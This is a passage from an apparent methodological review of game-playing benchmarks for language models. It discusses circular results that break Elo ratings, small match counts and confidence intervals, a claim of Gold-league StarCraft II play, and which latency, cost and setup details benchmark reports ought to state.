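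### When strategies beat each other in a circle

Both methods assume that one number per player is enough. This assumption can fail when strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Three hypothetical StarCraft bots could form such a cycle. Rush attacks early and beats Greedy, which has spent its money on bases. Greedy outgrows and beats Defensive, which has spent its money on towers. Defensive beats Rush because its towers stop the early attack. Each bot wins 90% of its games against the one it beats.

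| Tournament | Rush | Greedy | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One Rush, nine Greedy, one Defensive | 82% | 50% | 18% |

In the first tournament, all three get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match every time, but every match is lopsided. In the second, Rush looks far stronger than Defensive, although it would lose to Defensive nine times out of ten. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes this problem of near-identical entrants, which it calls clones. A language-model league can easily include clones, because one model entered at three levels of reasoning effort may play much the same way at each level.

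Elo can also predict results badly when there is no circle. In an example from the same paper, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Ratings that fit the first two results predict that A beats C only 57% of the time. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) likewise warns that win probabilities can be inconsistent in this way even when a game has no obvious circle.

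*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists StarCraft II, Age of Empires II and Dota 2 among the games in which researchers have observed circular results. TextCraft's tournament has a possible case. GPT-5.6 Luna beat DeepSeek V4 Pro 7–3, DeepSeek beat Qwen3.8-27B 6–4, and Qwen beat Luna 9–1. Given their ratings, Luna should have won about 58% of its games against Qwen, and a result of 1–9 or worse would occur less than once in 300 tries. But with 90 pairings, luck alone could produce a result this surprising in up to four in ten such tournaments. A real effect is still plausible because TextCraft's three infantry types counter each other in a circle.

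*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes giving each player extra numbers that describe its style, so that a prediction can depend on how two styles match up. A simpler remedy is to publish the result of every pairing, as Artiles and colleagues do.

### Eighteen games in Brood War Bench

Astra won all 18 of its matches at its highest reasoning effort. If its true win rate against this field were p, it would win all 18 with probability p¹⁸. That probability falls to 2.5% when p is 0.815, so the 95% interval starts at about 81%. The same method gives these intervals for the three effort settings:

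| Astra's reasoning effort | Wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 18 of 18 | 81% to 100% |
| Medium | 16 of 18 | 65% to 99% |
| Low | 14 of 18 | 52% to 94% |

The intervals overlap a great deal, and even the gap between the top and bottom rows could be due to chance. If every entry met every other entry once, each pair of the three settings played only one match.

To find out how many games would be enough, suppose one model wins a share p of its games against some opponent and another wins a share q. For a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs roughly

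n = 7.85 · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

games. For 80% and 90%, this comes to 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 games each. At the $10.54 per game that Swerdlow lists for Astra at its highest effort, 200 games would cost about $2,100 per model.

Playing the two models against each other would take far fewer matches than comparing their results against a shared opponent. Their odds against that opponent are 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, so if Bradley–Terry holds, the better model should win about 69% of their direct matches. About 50 matches would be enough to distinguish that rate from an even contest. This reduction depends on the two models not being part of a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

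*Beyond Scaling* doesn't state how many matches its models played, but the win rates strongly suggest there were few. All 14 turn-based rates equal fractions with a denominator of 16 or less, such as 1/13, 3/13 and 7/13, so most models probably played each of their 13 opponents about once. Qwen3-32B's record of seven wins in 13 matches has a 95% interval from 25% to 81%, a range of more than 400 points on the Elo scale. The leaderboard nevertheless lists its rating as 1,007 ± 12. Whatever the ± measures, it can't include the uncertainty from so few matches. The turn-based lead of Qwen's Thinking version over its Instruct version could also easily be due to chance.

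A large number of games can also mislead. In the small battles of *JEV-Star*, the combined system fought 105 times, but the three battles on each map shared one plan, so a single bad plan could lose all three. Its full-game comparison is much smaller, with one match for one system and four for the other. In StarSkirmish, each bot played 234 games. With that many games, luck alone would on average put no more than about 7 percentage points between the best and worst of five equally good bots. The win rates of Gemini 4 Argon's five bots spanned 18 points, which probably reflects real differences between them. Playing more games with the same five bots wouldn't show how good the model's next bot would be.

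### Gold league and beginner level

Ma and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned language models played on par with Gold-level people in StarCraft II. Gold is the third-lowest of the seven leagues on the game's ladder. The evidence is 40 games by one model, a fine-tuned Qwen with 1.8 billion parameters, against four people:

| Person | Ladder rating | Model's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 5,918 | 0 of 10 |
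| Grandmaster | 5,001 | 0 of 10 |
| Gold | 2,556 | 5 of 10 |
| New player | None | 10 of 10 |

The claim therefore rests on one Gold player. Five wins in ten games gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81% for the win rate, so the model could be about 250 Elo points weaker or stronger than this player. The model played nobody ranked between Gold and Grandmaster, which is a wide range of skill.

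The totals also don't show whether the Gold player learned. A player who loses the first five games and wins the next five has worked out how to beat the model, but has the same total as one who alternates wins and losses without learning. The order matters because Ma and colleagues' fine-tuned models mostly built one type of soldier, which people could learn to exploit.

The conditions were narrow too. The model always played Protoss against Zerg, and scripts placed its buildings and chose its soldiers' targets. Ma and colleagues also list its delay as only 64 milliseconds per step, compared with 1.2 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 2.3 seconds for GPT-4.

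Swerdlow's verdict that none of the much stronger models in Brood War Bench got beyond beginner level sounds like the opposite. But he was judging something quite different:

| | Ma and colleagues | Swerdlow |
|---|---|---|
| Game | StarCraft II | Brood War |
| Models | A small model trained on logs of this game | General models, including Astra and Fable |
| Time to respond | 64 milliseconds per step | Often dozens of seconds when harassed |
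| Evidence | Games against four people | The author's view of matches between models |

Both results can be right. A small model that responds quickly and has scripted soldiers may play about as well as an average player, while a far more capable model struggles because it has to run the whole match itself and takes too long over each decision. The results therefore don't show that the small Qwen is better at strategy than Astra.

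The two verdicts also concern different kinds of strength. Ma and colleagues measured how often a model beat a person who played normally. Swerdlow predicts that a beginner who attacks by building towers next to the enemy's base would win every time. The Qwen system might lose to that attack as well, even if it is Gold-level on average. Swerdlow bases his prediction on watching the matches and reports no games in which beginners tried the attack. Having ten beginners try it in a few games each against both systems would settle much of the question.

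### What a report should state

Researchers measure response latency in different ways, so a report needs to state its method. In the delay test of *OmniGameArena* (2026), the game pauses while a model responds, then runs for the same length of time before the action takes effect. The delay has to reflect only the model's own computing time, so the researchers left out agents whose timings also included queueing, network transfer or retries. GPT-5.5 had the highest average win rate in one set of two-player matches, 60%, though it took about 16 seconds per decision and the others took 4 to 7. Without the timings, a reader might have assumed that it won by being quick.

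The table lists what readers need in order to interpret a win rate, with examples from recent benchmarks.

| Item | What to state | Recent practice |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Whether the game waits, and for how long it runs between decisions | Kim and colleagues give both |
| Latency | The median and the slowest 5%, as well as the mean | *Orak* gives means; *The World Won't Wait* also gives medians and slow responses for some models |
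| Serving setup | Host, hardware, and whether timings include queues and retries | *Beyond Scaling* credits fast serving for one result but gives no timings |
| Order rate | What counts as an order, how many per minute, and how many fail | Artiles and colleagues count valid orders per tick; Swerdlow lists APM without a definition |
| Visibility | The fog rules and a complete sample observation | Artiles and colleagues print one |
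| Scripts | Everything that code decides for the model | Ma and colleagues and Kim and colleagues describe this |
| Opponents | Names, levels, styles and maps | McPheeters uses a fixed list; Wu and Hu vary the styles |
| Games | The number, an interval, and which games share a plan or program | Kim and colleagues and Artiles and colleagues give numbers and intervals |
| Cost | The average per game or task | Swerdlow, Artiles and colleagues, and McPheeters give it |

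Papers now report cost fairly often, perhaps because the differences between models are so large. In *The World Won't Wait*, GPT-6.1-sol cost 51 cents per task and Jev about one cent. Papers report latency and serving setup least well, although these matter most in live tests.

The Gold-level claim would be much easier to judge if it included the test conditions. A fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter model won five of ten games against one Gold-league Zerg player. The model played Protoss at 64 milliseconds per step, while scripts controlled the fighting.
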